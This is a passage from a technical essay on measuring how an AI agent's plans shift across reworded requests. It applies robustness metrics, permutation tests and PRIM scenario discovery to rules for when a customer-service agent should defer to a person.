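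$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

actions on average. That is 1 if all the actions are independent and $(n+1)/2$ if they form a single chain.

In plan 1, the refund depends on both the lookup and the check, which don't depend on each other. Removing the check affects two actions, swapping the check and the lookup affects none, and moving the refund to the front breaks both dependencies. The method gives the right answer in all three cases. But Tewari developed it for plans that fail during execution, and applying it to reworded requests would require someone to identify the dependencies correctly. An agent that doesn't know it needs to check the policy can't be relied on to include that dependency.

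### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Long rollouts are also harder to compare step by step. If one run makes an extra lookup at the start, its fifth action may respond to the same situation as another run's fourth. And after two runs diverge, they may face different situations that call for different actions.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, deal with this by matching actions according to the state in which the agent took them. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

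1. Run the agent $k$ times on the same task and record every action.
2. Describe the state before each action, including both the surroundings and what the agent has learned or done so far. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, this covers its location, the object it is holding, the commands available and the objects it has moved.
3. Merge equivalent states from different rollouts into a single node of a graph, with actions as the arrows between nodes.
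4. At each node $v$, compare the actions of the $n_v$ rollouts that acted there. Two actions count as the same only if their arguments match too. If $c_a$ of the rollouts chose action $a$, the share of pairs that agree, which is the node's score, is

$$S_v = \frac{\sum_a c_a (c_a - 1)}{n_v (n_v - 1)}.$$

5. Combine the nodes, weighting each by the number of rollouts that visited it, and divide by the total number of actions in all rollouts. If rollout $i$ contains $T_i$ actions, the overall consistency is

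$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}.$$

A node that only one rollout visits scores 0, since there is nothing to compare it with. If a rollout returns to a node, only its last action there counts.

Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B ten times on an ALFWorld task, putting a saltshaker on a cabinet, and all ten rollouts succeeded. Their 60 actions merged into 11 states. At the start, five rollouts used the command "look" and five went directly to the first countertop. Of the 45 pairs of rollouts, 20 chose the same action, so the score was $20/45 = 0.44$. The score was 0.60 in the state after "look" and 0.80 at the first countertop. All ten rollouts then reached the second countertop and took identical actions from there on, so every later shared state scored 1.

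The agent varied in how it searched for the saltshaker but not in what it did after finding it. A count of unique sequences would only have shown that the rollouts differed. Similarly, if a customer-service agent's rollouts opened different records first but agreed on the refund, that would be much less worrying than if they opened the same record first but disagreed on the refund.

The score still doesn't account for consequences. Suppose the state in the refund example records which facts the agent knows but not when it learned them. Plans 1 and 2 start the same way and diverge after looking up the order, so $S_G = 2/5$ and the distance is 0.60. Plans 1 and 3 start differently but reach the same state before the refund, so $S_G = 2/6$ and the distance is 0.67. As with edit distance, the harmless swap between plans 1 and 3 scores slightly worse than paying out without reading the policy.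 But the graph also shows where the plans diverge. At the node where the agent knows the order but not the policy, one run reads the policy and another pays out, and the company can give that node a high weight.

A low overall score can reflect looping as well as disagreement. Repeated visits to a state add to the total number of actions but not to the node's weight, so ten identical rollouts that revisit states score below 1. The score also depends on the description of the state. If the description leaves out a relevant fact, the method compares decisions that the agent made for different reasons. Few states will match if it includes irrelevant details.

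Ma and colleagues used only identical prompts, and their score separated successful from failed tasks with an average AUROC of 0.811. To measure plan instability with the graph, an evaluator could pool rollouts from several prompt wordings and leave the wording out of the state. The evaluator could then check at each node whether rollouts with the same wording agree more often than rollouts with different wordings.

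### Subtracting repeat-run variation

The same comparison works with any of these distances. Plan instability is the average distance between runs with different wordings minus the average distance between runs with the same wording:

$$I = \bar{d}_{\text{between}} - \bar{d}_{\text{within}}.$$

If runs with different paraphrases are 0.45 apart on average and repeated runs of one paraphrase are 0.20 apart, the plan instability is $0.45 - 0.20 = 0.25$. The company's twelve runs form 66 pairs, of which 12 are within a version and 54 are between versions. If the wording had no effect, the two averages would be about equal and the plan instability would be close to zero, sometimes slightly negative. The within-version average must leave out the distance from each run to itself, because those zeros would lower the average and make the plan instability too high.

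Both averages are worth keeping along with the difference. An agent with averages of 0.45 and 0.43 has a plan instability of only 0.02, but it is erratic on every wording, which may itself be a reason to defer.

Background variation depends heavily on what is measured. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases, so removing the background variation would hardly change the result.

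The proportions can be very different elsewhere. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the answers were, and repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas produced, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. With one run per prompt, an evaluator could easily have mistaken that random variation for an effect of the prompt. Neither result comes from agents, so a company would have to measure the random variation in its own tasks.

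*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with twelve altered versions of every task. Each version removed, added or falsified information in one place, such as the user's request or a tool's description. The study measured success and rollout length but not the distance between plans. With Hunyuan-3-High, for example, the alterations raised the average number of tokens in a successful rollout by 73% but barely moved the median, because a few rollouts became very long. Length is a weak substitute for plan distance, since cancelling an account and changing its tariff may take the same number of steps.

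Each model also ran each altered task only once, so there is no within-version average to subtract. Many of the alterations, such as removing a detail, should change the plan.

### Testing whether the gap is real

With only a few runs, a gap of 0.25 could be luck. *Distribution-based perturbation analysis*, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) introduced in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, is a way to check. It collects $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the altered one, then builds two sets of similarity scores:

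$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}.$$

$P_0$ contains the similarity scores between pairs of original outputs, and $P_1$ contains the scores between the original outputs and those from the altered prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$. Rauba and colleagues measured similarity with text embeddings, but for plans the similarity $s$ could be 1 minus any of the distances above.

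The test then asks how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. If the alteration makes no difference, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary. So the test mixes all $2k$ outputs, deals them into two new groups at random, and recalculates the effect. After $B$ reshuffles, of which $c$ give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

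*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that the reshuffling should apply to the outputs, not the similarity scores. One unusual output affects every score that involves it, so the scores aren't independent. For agents, the runs must be independent too. If one dry run changes the test database and the next run sees the change, the labels are no longer interchangeable, so the evaluator needs to reset the database between runs.

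In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" followed by a role in front of a medical question. With GPT-4, the effect was 0.32 for a comedian, which was statistically significant, and 0.22 for a doctor, which random variation could easily have produced. They also suggest testing both changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different patient name, and changes that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group.

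The number of runs limits what the test can detect. If the company tests the gap $I$ between two wordings with three runs of each, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however different the plans are. Five runs of each wording allow 126 groupings, so the p-value can fall to about 0.008, which is below the 0.05 threshold. Testing several rewordings separately increases the chance of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so three rewordings lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

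The company can avoid much of this by testing all four versions together. There are 15,400 ways to split twelve runs into four groups of three, so a single test of the overall gap can reach a very small p-value without more runs. That test would show that the wording matters but not which version is responsible.

The decision to defer should depend on the size of the gap, measured with a distance that reflects the consequences. With enough runs, even a trivial preference for opening one record before another becomes statistically significant, so a low p-value alone doesn't mean that the agent should defer. A high p-value doesn't prove that the plan is stable, since there may be too few runs or the distance may not capture the relevant difference.

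## Scoring a plan across many versions of the situation

Plan distance measures how much an agent's plans differ, but not whether the difference will hurt anyone. To find that out, the company can score each distinct plan from its test runs in several versions of the customer's situation.

The rewordings supply the candidate plans, but they leave the situation unchanged, so each plan would get the same score under every wording. The company needs situations that differ in important facts the agent doesn't know.

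Investment planners already work this way. In *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, Bonzanigo and Kalra (2014) re-examined a 2006 World Bank project on Turkey's electricity supply, in which decision makers had originally preferred to renovate a coal plant. They scored the options in 500 possible futures with different values for seven uncertain factors, checking whether each option was the cheapest source of electricity and returned at least 12% a year.

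A review of ten World Bank projects found that analysts usually tested only the option they already preferred, often changing their assumptions by just 20%. A company could easily make the same mistake by testing only its agent's first plan, and only in situations much like the expected one.

### Three options and four kinds of account

Suppose a customer writes "end my plan" while the billing system is down, so the agent can't see what kind of account the customer has. Depending on the wording, it proposes to close the account today (plan A) or at the end of the month (plan B). It could also defer by passing the request to a person. The company scores each option from 0 to 100 for four kinds of account:

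| Option | Monthly account | Unpaid invoice | Free trial | Prepaid year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: close today | 100 | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| Plan B: close at the end of the month | 80 | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| Defer to a person | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

These scores are illustrative. Plan A does badly for a prepaid customer because it wipes out months of service the customer has paid for, while plan B leaves a few weeks to reverse the mistake. Deferral gets 55 in every version because a person will get the answer right, but the customer has to wait and the company has to pay for the person's time.

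Plan A is best for three kinds of account, deferral is best for the fourth, and Plan B is never best. The company's choice depends on how it reduces each row to a single number.

### Turning the scores into one number

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the common robustness metrics all follow the same three steps. Each metric starts from the performance $f(x,s)$ of an option $x$ in a scenario $s$. Here, a scenario is a kind of account.

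1. **Transform the performance values.** The analyst can keep the original scores, convert them to regret, or record only whether each one passes a threshold.
2. **Select scenarios.** The metric can use all of them, only the worst, or something in between, such as the 90th percentile.
3. **Calculate the metric.** If several values remain, the analyst combines them, for example by taking their mean or measuring their spread. If only one remains, it is the result.

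The table applies five metrics to the example. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of scenarios, $f^*(s)$ is the best score of any option in scenario $s$, $c$ is a threshold (60 here), and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of an option's scores.

| Metric | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Deferral | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean performance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_s f(x,s)$ | 76.25 | 71.25 | 55 | A |
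| Maximin (highest worst score) | $\min_s f(x,s)$ | 20 | 50 | 55 | Deferral |
| Minimax regret (lowest maximum regret) | $\max_s\,[f^*(s)-f(x,s)]$ | 35 | 20 | 45 | B |
| Satisficing (share of scenarios that pass) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \mathbf{1}[f(x,s)\ge c]$ | 75% | 75% | 0% | A or B |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | $\mu_x/\sigma_x$ | 2.3 | 5.7 | Unlimited | Deferral |

**Mean performance** treats the four kinds of account as equally likely and is risk-neutral, so a 20-point gain on one account makes up for a 20-point loss on another. Plan A scores highest because its lead on three accounts outweighs its poor result on the fourth. If the company knows how common prepaid years are, it can weight the mean accordingly. With the other three kinds equally likely, plan A has the highest mean as long as fewer than about 36% of these customers have prepaid. Plan B is best between 36% and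 82%, and deferral is best above that. A rough estimate of the prepaid share is therefore enough if it shows which range the share falls in.

**Maximin** scores each plan by its worst case alone, which suits someone who can't accept a very bad result. It picks deferral over plan B because deferral scores five points higher on a prepaid account, even though it scores 20 to 25 points lower on each of the others. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes such choices as often too conservative. The problem is worse when deferral has the same moderate score everywhere. A thorough tester will nearly always find some situation in which a plan scores lower than that, so maximin will send nearly every request to a person.

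**Minimax regret** measures how far each option's score falls below the best score for the same account, then picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. The best scores are 100, 95, 90 and 55. Plan A has a regret of 35 on a prepaid account and none elsewhere. Plan B's regrets are 20, 15, 15 and 5, and deferral's are 45, 40, 35 and 0. Plan B wins because it is never more than 20 points below the best choice. *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) recommends regret for people who worry about having made the "wrong" decision in hindsight and may prefer an option that is always close to the best, even if it is never the best.

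McPhail and colleagues (2018) give maximin and minimax regret both the highest rating for risk aversion, though they call the ratings subjective. For a deferral rule, minimax regret is the more sensible starting point because it counts an unnecessary handover as a mistake, with a regret of 45 on a monthly account, and maximin doesn't.

With minimax regret, however, the choice can depend on plans nobody would use. Suppose the agent also produces a plan C that scores 100 on a prepaid account and 0 on every other kind. The best score for a prepaid account is now 100, so plan B's maximum regret rises to 50 while deferral's stays at 45. Deferral now wins, although the scores for A, B and deferral haven't changed. Since an agent's candidate plans come from random sampling, one more test run could change the decision, so the company should at least fix the number of runs in advance.

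**Satisficing** counts how often an option meets a threshold, so the choice of threshold sets the attitude to risk. At a threshold of 60, plans A and B tie. At 55, only deferral passes every time, and at 85, only plan A ever passes. The metric ignores how badly an option fails, so it suits hard requirements. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city whose water supply must meet demand. For an agent, a ban on unauthorised payments would be a similar requirement.

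**Variance-based metrics** assume a dislike of unpredictable results. The ratio in the table comes from *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018), which uses it alongside maximum regret. The ratio is a poor main rule for deferral. Deferral's scores don't vary, so its ratio has no upper limit, even if it scored 5 every time. The ratio also penalizes plans for good surprises. If plan B scored 100 instead of 80 on a monthly account, its ratio would fall from 5.7 to 4.3. McPhail and colleagues' 2021 guidance generally treats variability as a secondary metric, which seems right here too.

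The example was designed to make the metrics disagree, but they often agree. In a 2018 paper, McPhail and colleagues compared rankings of options on five objectives in three water-management problems. Minimax regret and the mean put pairs of options in the same order 89% to 100% of the time. Maximin and the mean agreed at least 90% of the time on four objectives but only 41% of the time on the fifth, the reliability of Adelaide's water supply. Many of the options for Adelaide had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, so they tied under maximin.

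### When a change of plan makes little difference

An agent's plan can change across versions of the situation even when the outcome barely does. Suppose an agent wavers between two plans, X and Y, that make the same checks in a different order. On the four kinds of account, X scores 100, 95, 90 and 88, and Y scores 98, 96, 89 and 90. The two may look very different by edit distance, as the swapped steps in the refund example did. But each has a maximum regret of only 2, while deferral has a maximum regret of 45. Sending these requests to a person would lose the company about 38 points on average.

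The same scores show how much asking the customer would help. If the answer revealed the kind of account, the agent could choose the best option each time. In the original example, this would raise the average from 76.25 with plan A to 85, a gain of up to 8.75 points before counting the trouble of asking. With X and Y, the gain would be only 0.75. The agent in the original example therefore has much more reason to ask, even though both agents change their plan when the wording changes.

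Rabanser and colleagues measure the two kinds of instability separately, though only across repeated runs of identical prompts. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate $\hat p$ is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. An agent that succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five scores 1, while one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. They also found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order of those actions. If rewording has a similar effect, an order-sensitive measure will often detect instability that doesn't affect the result.

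A change of direction can even be an improvement. In *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a strategy that searched among candidate actions scored only 0.79 for faithfulness to its targets because it changed them along the way, but it had the best physical results of the strategies compared.

Conversely, the outcome can change a great deal while the best plan stays the same. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweet manufacturer choosing a blend of ingredients. The highest possible profit is $2,800 at the true price of glucose syrup and would be $3,250 at the outdated price in the records. The best blend is the same at both prices, so the regret from not knowing the true one is zero. The price of maltose also affects profit, but it does change the best blend, so asking about it is worthwhile. A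 variance-based metric would count both ingredients' prices as sources of risk.

### Scoring plans without a simulation model

An agent can use the same arithmetic, but it usually has to get the scores from a different source. Planners tend to have a simulation model that calculates how each option performs. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 model structures to choose the climate policy with the lowest maximum regret. An agent often has only its own estimate of how well a plan will work. If it has misunderstood the refund policy, that mistake will probably affect both the plan and its score, and a bad plan will look robust for every kind of account.

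Unlike a power plant, which can't turn into something else when fuel prices rise, an agent can react to what it finds. An agent following plan A might notice a prepaid balance just before closing the account and stop. Scoring plan A as a fixed list of actions would make the agent look worse than it is. If the company lets the agent react during the test, it is scoring the agent's whole way of handling the request, and it should repeat each run because the reactions will vary.

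A sandbox or cloned environment is probably the best substitute for a planner's model. The company copies its customer database, creates one account of each kind, and carries out each plan on the copy. This catches mistakes the agent wouldn't predict, such as a closure that also deletes unused credit. The scores can be exact if the environment is very small. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) uses test worlds small enough for a program to check every possibility and calculate the regret of each step. In some of those worlds, even reading a record is a mistake, because it can block a change the agent needs to make.

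A copy of a database doesn't include the customers, so the company may need a language model to play them. Tang and colleagues compared 19 people with a simulated user in planning tasks where the user knew facts that the agent didn't. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. A test with such a helpful simulated customer could make risky plans look easier to correct than they are. After Tang and colleagues calibrated a simulator on the human conversations, its replies left out the fact 48% of the time.

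For problems with clear quantities, a solver can do the scoring. In *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026), a language model turns a written description into a mathematical problem, which standard software then solves for a robust plan, meaning one that holds up under different assumptions. When the assumed structure of the problem was wrong, the robust plan had over 90% less regret on average than a plan based on single estimates. A reasoning model that received the correct numbers and solved the problem itself had about 47 times as much regret as the robust plan. But the solver only uses what the language model puts into the problem, so the scores won't reflect prepaid accounts if the description leaves them out.

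A separate evaluator, usually another language model, can score almost any plan, but its judgements need checking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human annotators on answer quality and found agreement in 41 of 57 cases. Fixed answer keys can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues note that earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions.

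Scoring errors matter most for metrics that depend on a single extreme value. If an evaluator gave plan A 40 points instead of 20 on a prepaid account, A's maximum regret would fall to 15 and A would replace plan B as the minimax regret choice. If the evaluator scored plan B six points too high on the same account, B would replace deferral as the maximin choice. With 500 scenarios, one wrong score would hardly affect the mean, but it could determine the worst case. The 90th-percentile version of minimax regret is less fragile because it ignores the most extreme tenth of the scenarios. But some of those may be real disasters, so a person should look at them before the company leaves them out.

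Random errors also tend to exaggerate regret. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and regret measures every option against it. Plans X and Y differ by at most two points on any account, so an evaluator whose scores vary by ten points from one reading to the next could make the choice between them look important. Averaging several readings of each score reduces the exaggeration, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects every reading.

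### How close existing tests come

Using robustness metrics to decide when an unstable agent should defer is still a proposal. The closest tests calculate the value of asking a question, as in the 8.75 points above. They start from the agent's guesses about what the user wants, not from how its plan changes when the wording changes, and they use the mean rather than the worst case or maximum regret.

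Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method lists possible meanings of a request and gives each a weight. A language model then scores candidate answers against each meaning, and the agent asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions just to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Plan instability likewise measures uncertainty but not the stakes, so a rule based on it alone may also ask too often.

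Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Without tuning, the rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives to each task. It did less well when the penalty for asking a question was very large. At the largest penalty in one series of tests, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The probabilities came from the model itself and were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, which is a concern because medical diagnosis was the high-stakes task.

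Telling an agent that mistakes carry a high penalty may not be enough to make it defer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering even when abstaining would have been better, so their regret grew with the penalty. This suggests the company should calculate the metric and apply the rule outside the model.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to using regret directly. It consists of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated user knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver works out how much it matters if the agent doesn't know a particular fact $h$:

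$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the problem without the fact, $\theta_h$ is the problem with it, and $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. If $\Delta_h$ is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so asking about it can't improve the decision. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for the first vehicle matters, but a similar deadline for the second vehicle makes no difference.

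The agents were poor at telling facts that changed the best plan from similar facts that didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the first kind and 32% to 41% of the second. Across all four models tested, 58% to 98% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models received every fact at the start. An agent that can't tell which facts matter is unlikely to choose good scenarios for testing its own plans, so the company would do better to write the list of scenarios itself.

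That list should include combinations of facts. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides had a regret of zero when it was the only change to the records, but 0.141 once the other missing facts were in place.

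## Finding the conditions under which a plan breaks

Listing combinations of facts by hand soon becomes impractical. Ten details that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, most of which probably make no difference to the agent. Planners handle this with vulnerability analysis, which searches many test results for a short description of the conditions under which a plan fails. A company can turn that description into a deferral rule, such as "defer if the date is missing." Checking that rule takes a line of code, so it is faster and cheaper than running the agent twelve times on every request.

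### Robust decision making

Vulnerability analysis is the central stage of robust decision making, a procedure that *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) demonstrates on pollution control over the 21st century. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Propose a plan.
2. Run it through many scenarios that vary everything the planners are unsure about.
3. Mark the scenarios in which it fails.
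4. Find a simple rule that describes the marked scenarios.
5. Change the plan or add a hedge against those conditions, weigh up what the protection costs, and repeat.

Planners also call steps 2 to 4 scenario discovery. A failure can be a missed goal or high regret, which Uncertain Futures' online guide *scenario discovery* describes as a result far below that of the best policy. For an agent, the "plan" in step 1 is its whole way of handling a type of request, and the hedge in step 5 is deferral.

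Scenario discovery runs combinations of uncertainties first and narrows the list afterwards. In many scenario exercises, people instead cut a long list of uncertainties down to a few big trends before exploring them. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that this loses interesting combinations before anyone has looked at them. A company that tests only the three perturbations its engineers worry about most narrows the list too early.

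### The Patient Rule Induction Method

The usual tool for step 4 is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* as a general way to find groups of cases with unusually high values. It is still the predominant algorithm for scenario discovery, according to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. PRIM looks for a "box", meaning a set of limits on the inputs, such as "the message has no date and the tool took over four seconds to respond". The algorithm works by trimming:

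1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. List the slices that could come off. For a numerical input such as response time, these are the top and bottom few percent of runs. For a category, each slice is all the runs in that category.
3. Remove the slice that most improves the failure rate among the remaining runs, in the sense of making it higher.
4. Repeat until the box is very small, and keep a record of every box along the way.
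5. Try adding slices back, in case an earlier cut took off too much.
6. Let a person choose one of the recorded boxes, then set its runs aside and search the rest for another box.

The method is "patient" because it takes thin slices, so one bad cut does limited damage. Cuts along categories can be large, however, and most of the conditions that matter to an agent are categories. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen show that, under the simplest scoring rule, these large cuts can crowd out better, thinner ones. Friedman and Fisher had already suggested correcting for this by dividing the rise in the failure rate by the number of runs removed. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested this correction on published cases and got better descriptions of the data.

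Two measures describe a box. If there are $F$ failures in total, and the box holds $n$ runs of which $f$ fail, then

$$\text{share of failures caught} = \frac{f}{F}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{f}{n}.$$

Planners call the first measure coverage and the second density. Coverage here is unrelated to task coverage, the share of tasks an agent handles itself. Making a box larger usually raises its coverage but lowers its density.

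### From 200 runs to a rule

Suppose a customer asks the subscription company to "cancel the subscription that renews on 3 March". The agent searches for the customer's name. If it finds two subscriptions, it uses the date to tell them apart.

The company does 200 dry runs, varying the wording and length of the message, whether it includes the date, whether the search returns one match or two, and the tool's response time. A run fails if the agent cancels the wrong subscription, guesses between two, or does nothing. In this invented example, 40 runs fail, so the base rate of failure is 20%.

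| | One match | Two matches |
|---|---|---|
| Date given | 1 failure in 50 runs | 4 failures in 50 runs |
| Date missing | 3 failures in 50 runs | 32 failures in 50 runs |

Removing every run with one match leaves 100 runs with 36 failures, which raises the failure rate from 20% to 36%. Removing the runs with a date would raise it to 35%. Removing the ten runs with the fastest response times would raise it to only 21% even if none of them had failed. So PRIM first removes the runs with one match and then those with a date.

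The resulting box contains 50 runs, 32 of which failed. That is a purity of 64%, more than three times the base rate, and the box contains 80% of all failures. The corresponding rule is "defer when the date is missing and the tool returns two matches". Deferring here only means asking the customer which subscription to cancel.

| Rule | Runs deferred | Failures caught | Purity | Failure rate in the other runs |
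|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matches | 100 | 90% | 36% | 4.0% |
| Date missing | 100 | 88% | 35% | 5.0% |
| Date missing and two matches | 50 | 80% | 64% | 5.3% |

The combined rule defers half as often as either simple rule, and the failure rate among the remaining runs is only slightly higher. PRIM could keep trimming the box by removing the five runs with the longest messages. That might leave 45 runs with 30 failures, which would raise the purity to 67% but catch only 75% of the failures. It would also add a condition about message length that nobody can explain, so it seems better to stop before this step.

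The company can apply the rule only between the search and the cancellation, because it doesn't know the number of matches until the search is done. PRIM doesn't account for when each input becomes known, so the analyst has to leave out inputs that the agent's software can't observe before it acts, such as whether the customer has another subscription under a different name.

The 80% figure also depends on the mix of test runs. The company left out the date in half of them, but real customers may omit it more or less often. Suppose that 2% of real requests have both problems, 18% lack only the date, 8% have only the second match, and 72% have neither. If the failure rate in each group stays the same, the agent fails on about 4.4% of requests, and the rule catches only 29% of those failures. Its purity is still 64%, so it remains a good rule for the cases it covers. Most of the failures it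 misses come from common kinds of requests on which the agent rarely fails.

### Checking the box

Real analyses involve the same compromises. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reworks a well-known study of a proposal to get 25% of US electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Of the 882 simulation runs, 89 counted as failures because their costs were unacceptably high. PRIM found a box containing only failures, but it had six conditions and contained only 51% of all the failures. An earlier box on the same path had four conditions and contained 75% of the failures, with a purity of 77%.

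To see which conditions were reliable, the tutorial repeats the search on ten resampled versions of the data. Three conditions appeared every time: scarce biomass, transport demand that responds weakly to price, and an expensive backup supply of biomass. The fourth, biofuel production cost, appeared nine times but failed a significance test. Dropping it left a box that contained 76% of the failures, and 72% of the cases in that box were failures. The algorithm found no acceptable second box for the other 21 failures.

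Small samples make such checks more important. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) shows that PRIM's boxes can be largely random when there are few runs, because each cut relies on the failure rate in one thin slice. With 200 runs and slices of 5%, the first slice holds ten runs. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one such slice in nine contains no failures by chance. The two yes-or-no conditions in the subscription example are safer, since each cut compares large groups. But with 32 failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate in the box could plausibly be from 50% to 76%. It is probably a little below 64%, because PRIM chose the box for having so many failures. The company should test the rule on fresh runs before relying on it.

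Arzamasov and Böhm propose training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the real runs. The forest then predicts the results for many untested combinations, and PRIM searches those predictions. In their experiments, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. The company could also skip PRIM and let the forest decide when to defer, since software doesn't need a readable rule, but a readable rule is easier for people to check. A person who reads "date missing and two matches" can tell that it makes sense, and would probably notice if the rule depended on an accident of the test set-up.

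Purity is harder to interpret for an agent than for most planning models, because an agent's results can vary between runs on the same inputs. A purity of 64% might mean that the agent fails about two times in three on every request in the box, or that it always fails on some requests because of an unrecorded condition and never fails on the others. Running each request several times would distinguish these cases. If the same requests fail every time, the company should look for another condition. If the results vary from run to run, trimming the box further won't help.

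Some failures don't fit in a box. If an agent fails whenever a refund exceeds the account balance, fixed limits on the two amounts can't describe the failure. Some newer algorithms allow slanted boundaries, but ter Horst and colleagues found that the one they tested did no better than PRIM or ordinary decision trees. In the refund example, the company could add the difference between the two amounts as another input.

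In *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2024) compare methods by interpretability, flexibility and accuracy. Their advice on interpretability depends on the purpose of the analysis. They distinguish five purposes, including choosing between policies and designing adaptive systems. A deferral rule is closest to an adaptive system.

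### Signposts and triggers

In adaptive planning, people decide in advance what would make them change the plan. A signpost is something they monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they take a prepared action. A water company might monitor yearly demand and start building a reservoir once demand reaches 90% of supply.

The subscription rule has the same parts. The signposts are the number of matches and whether the message contains a date. The trigger is two matches with no date, and the prepared action is to ask the customer a question. The main difference is the time available. The water company watches a slow trend for years, and a few weeks' delay may do little harm, but the agent's software has to check the trigger in the moment between the search and the cancellation.

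The subscription company gets much more feedback than the water company. The water company may reach its trigger once in thirty years, whereas a business with ten thousand requests a week would reach its own about 200 times a week, given the 2% share above. The subscription company can also set a trigger for reviewing the rule itself. For example, it could repeat the whole analysis if the failure rate among requests outside the box rises from about 3% to 6%.

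### Searching for unstable conditions

The 200 runs in the example were spread evenly over the conditions. When each run takes a lot of time or computation, testers may prefer a search that uses earlier results to choose the next test. One such method, adaptive stress testing, treats the tester as an opponent who earns a reward for making a system misbehave. Engineers have used it on aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards the opponent for failures that are both severe and likely, so that the search doesn't focus entirely on very unlikely events.

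The search method is often Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree adds another change to the test, and the algorithm has to divide its runs between branches that have already produced failures and branches it has hardly tried. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, who use it to find questions that language models get wrong, choose the branch $v$ below a point $u$ with the highest value of

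$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of tests from that branch that failed, $N$ is the number of visits so far, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Huang and colleagues then group similar failures and compare those at the edge of each group with the nearest questions that the model got right. The comparison helps to show where a weakness stops, as the edges of a box do.

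Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a car in a highway simulator. At each moment, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses between accelerating, slowing down, staying as it is, and merging left or right. The opponent can make nine changes to the prompt:

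- ask for conservative or aggressive driving (two changes);
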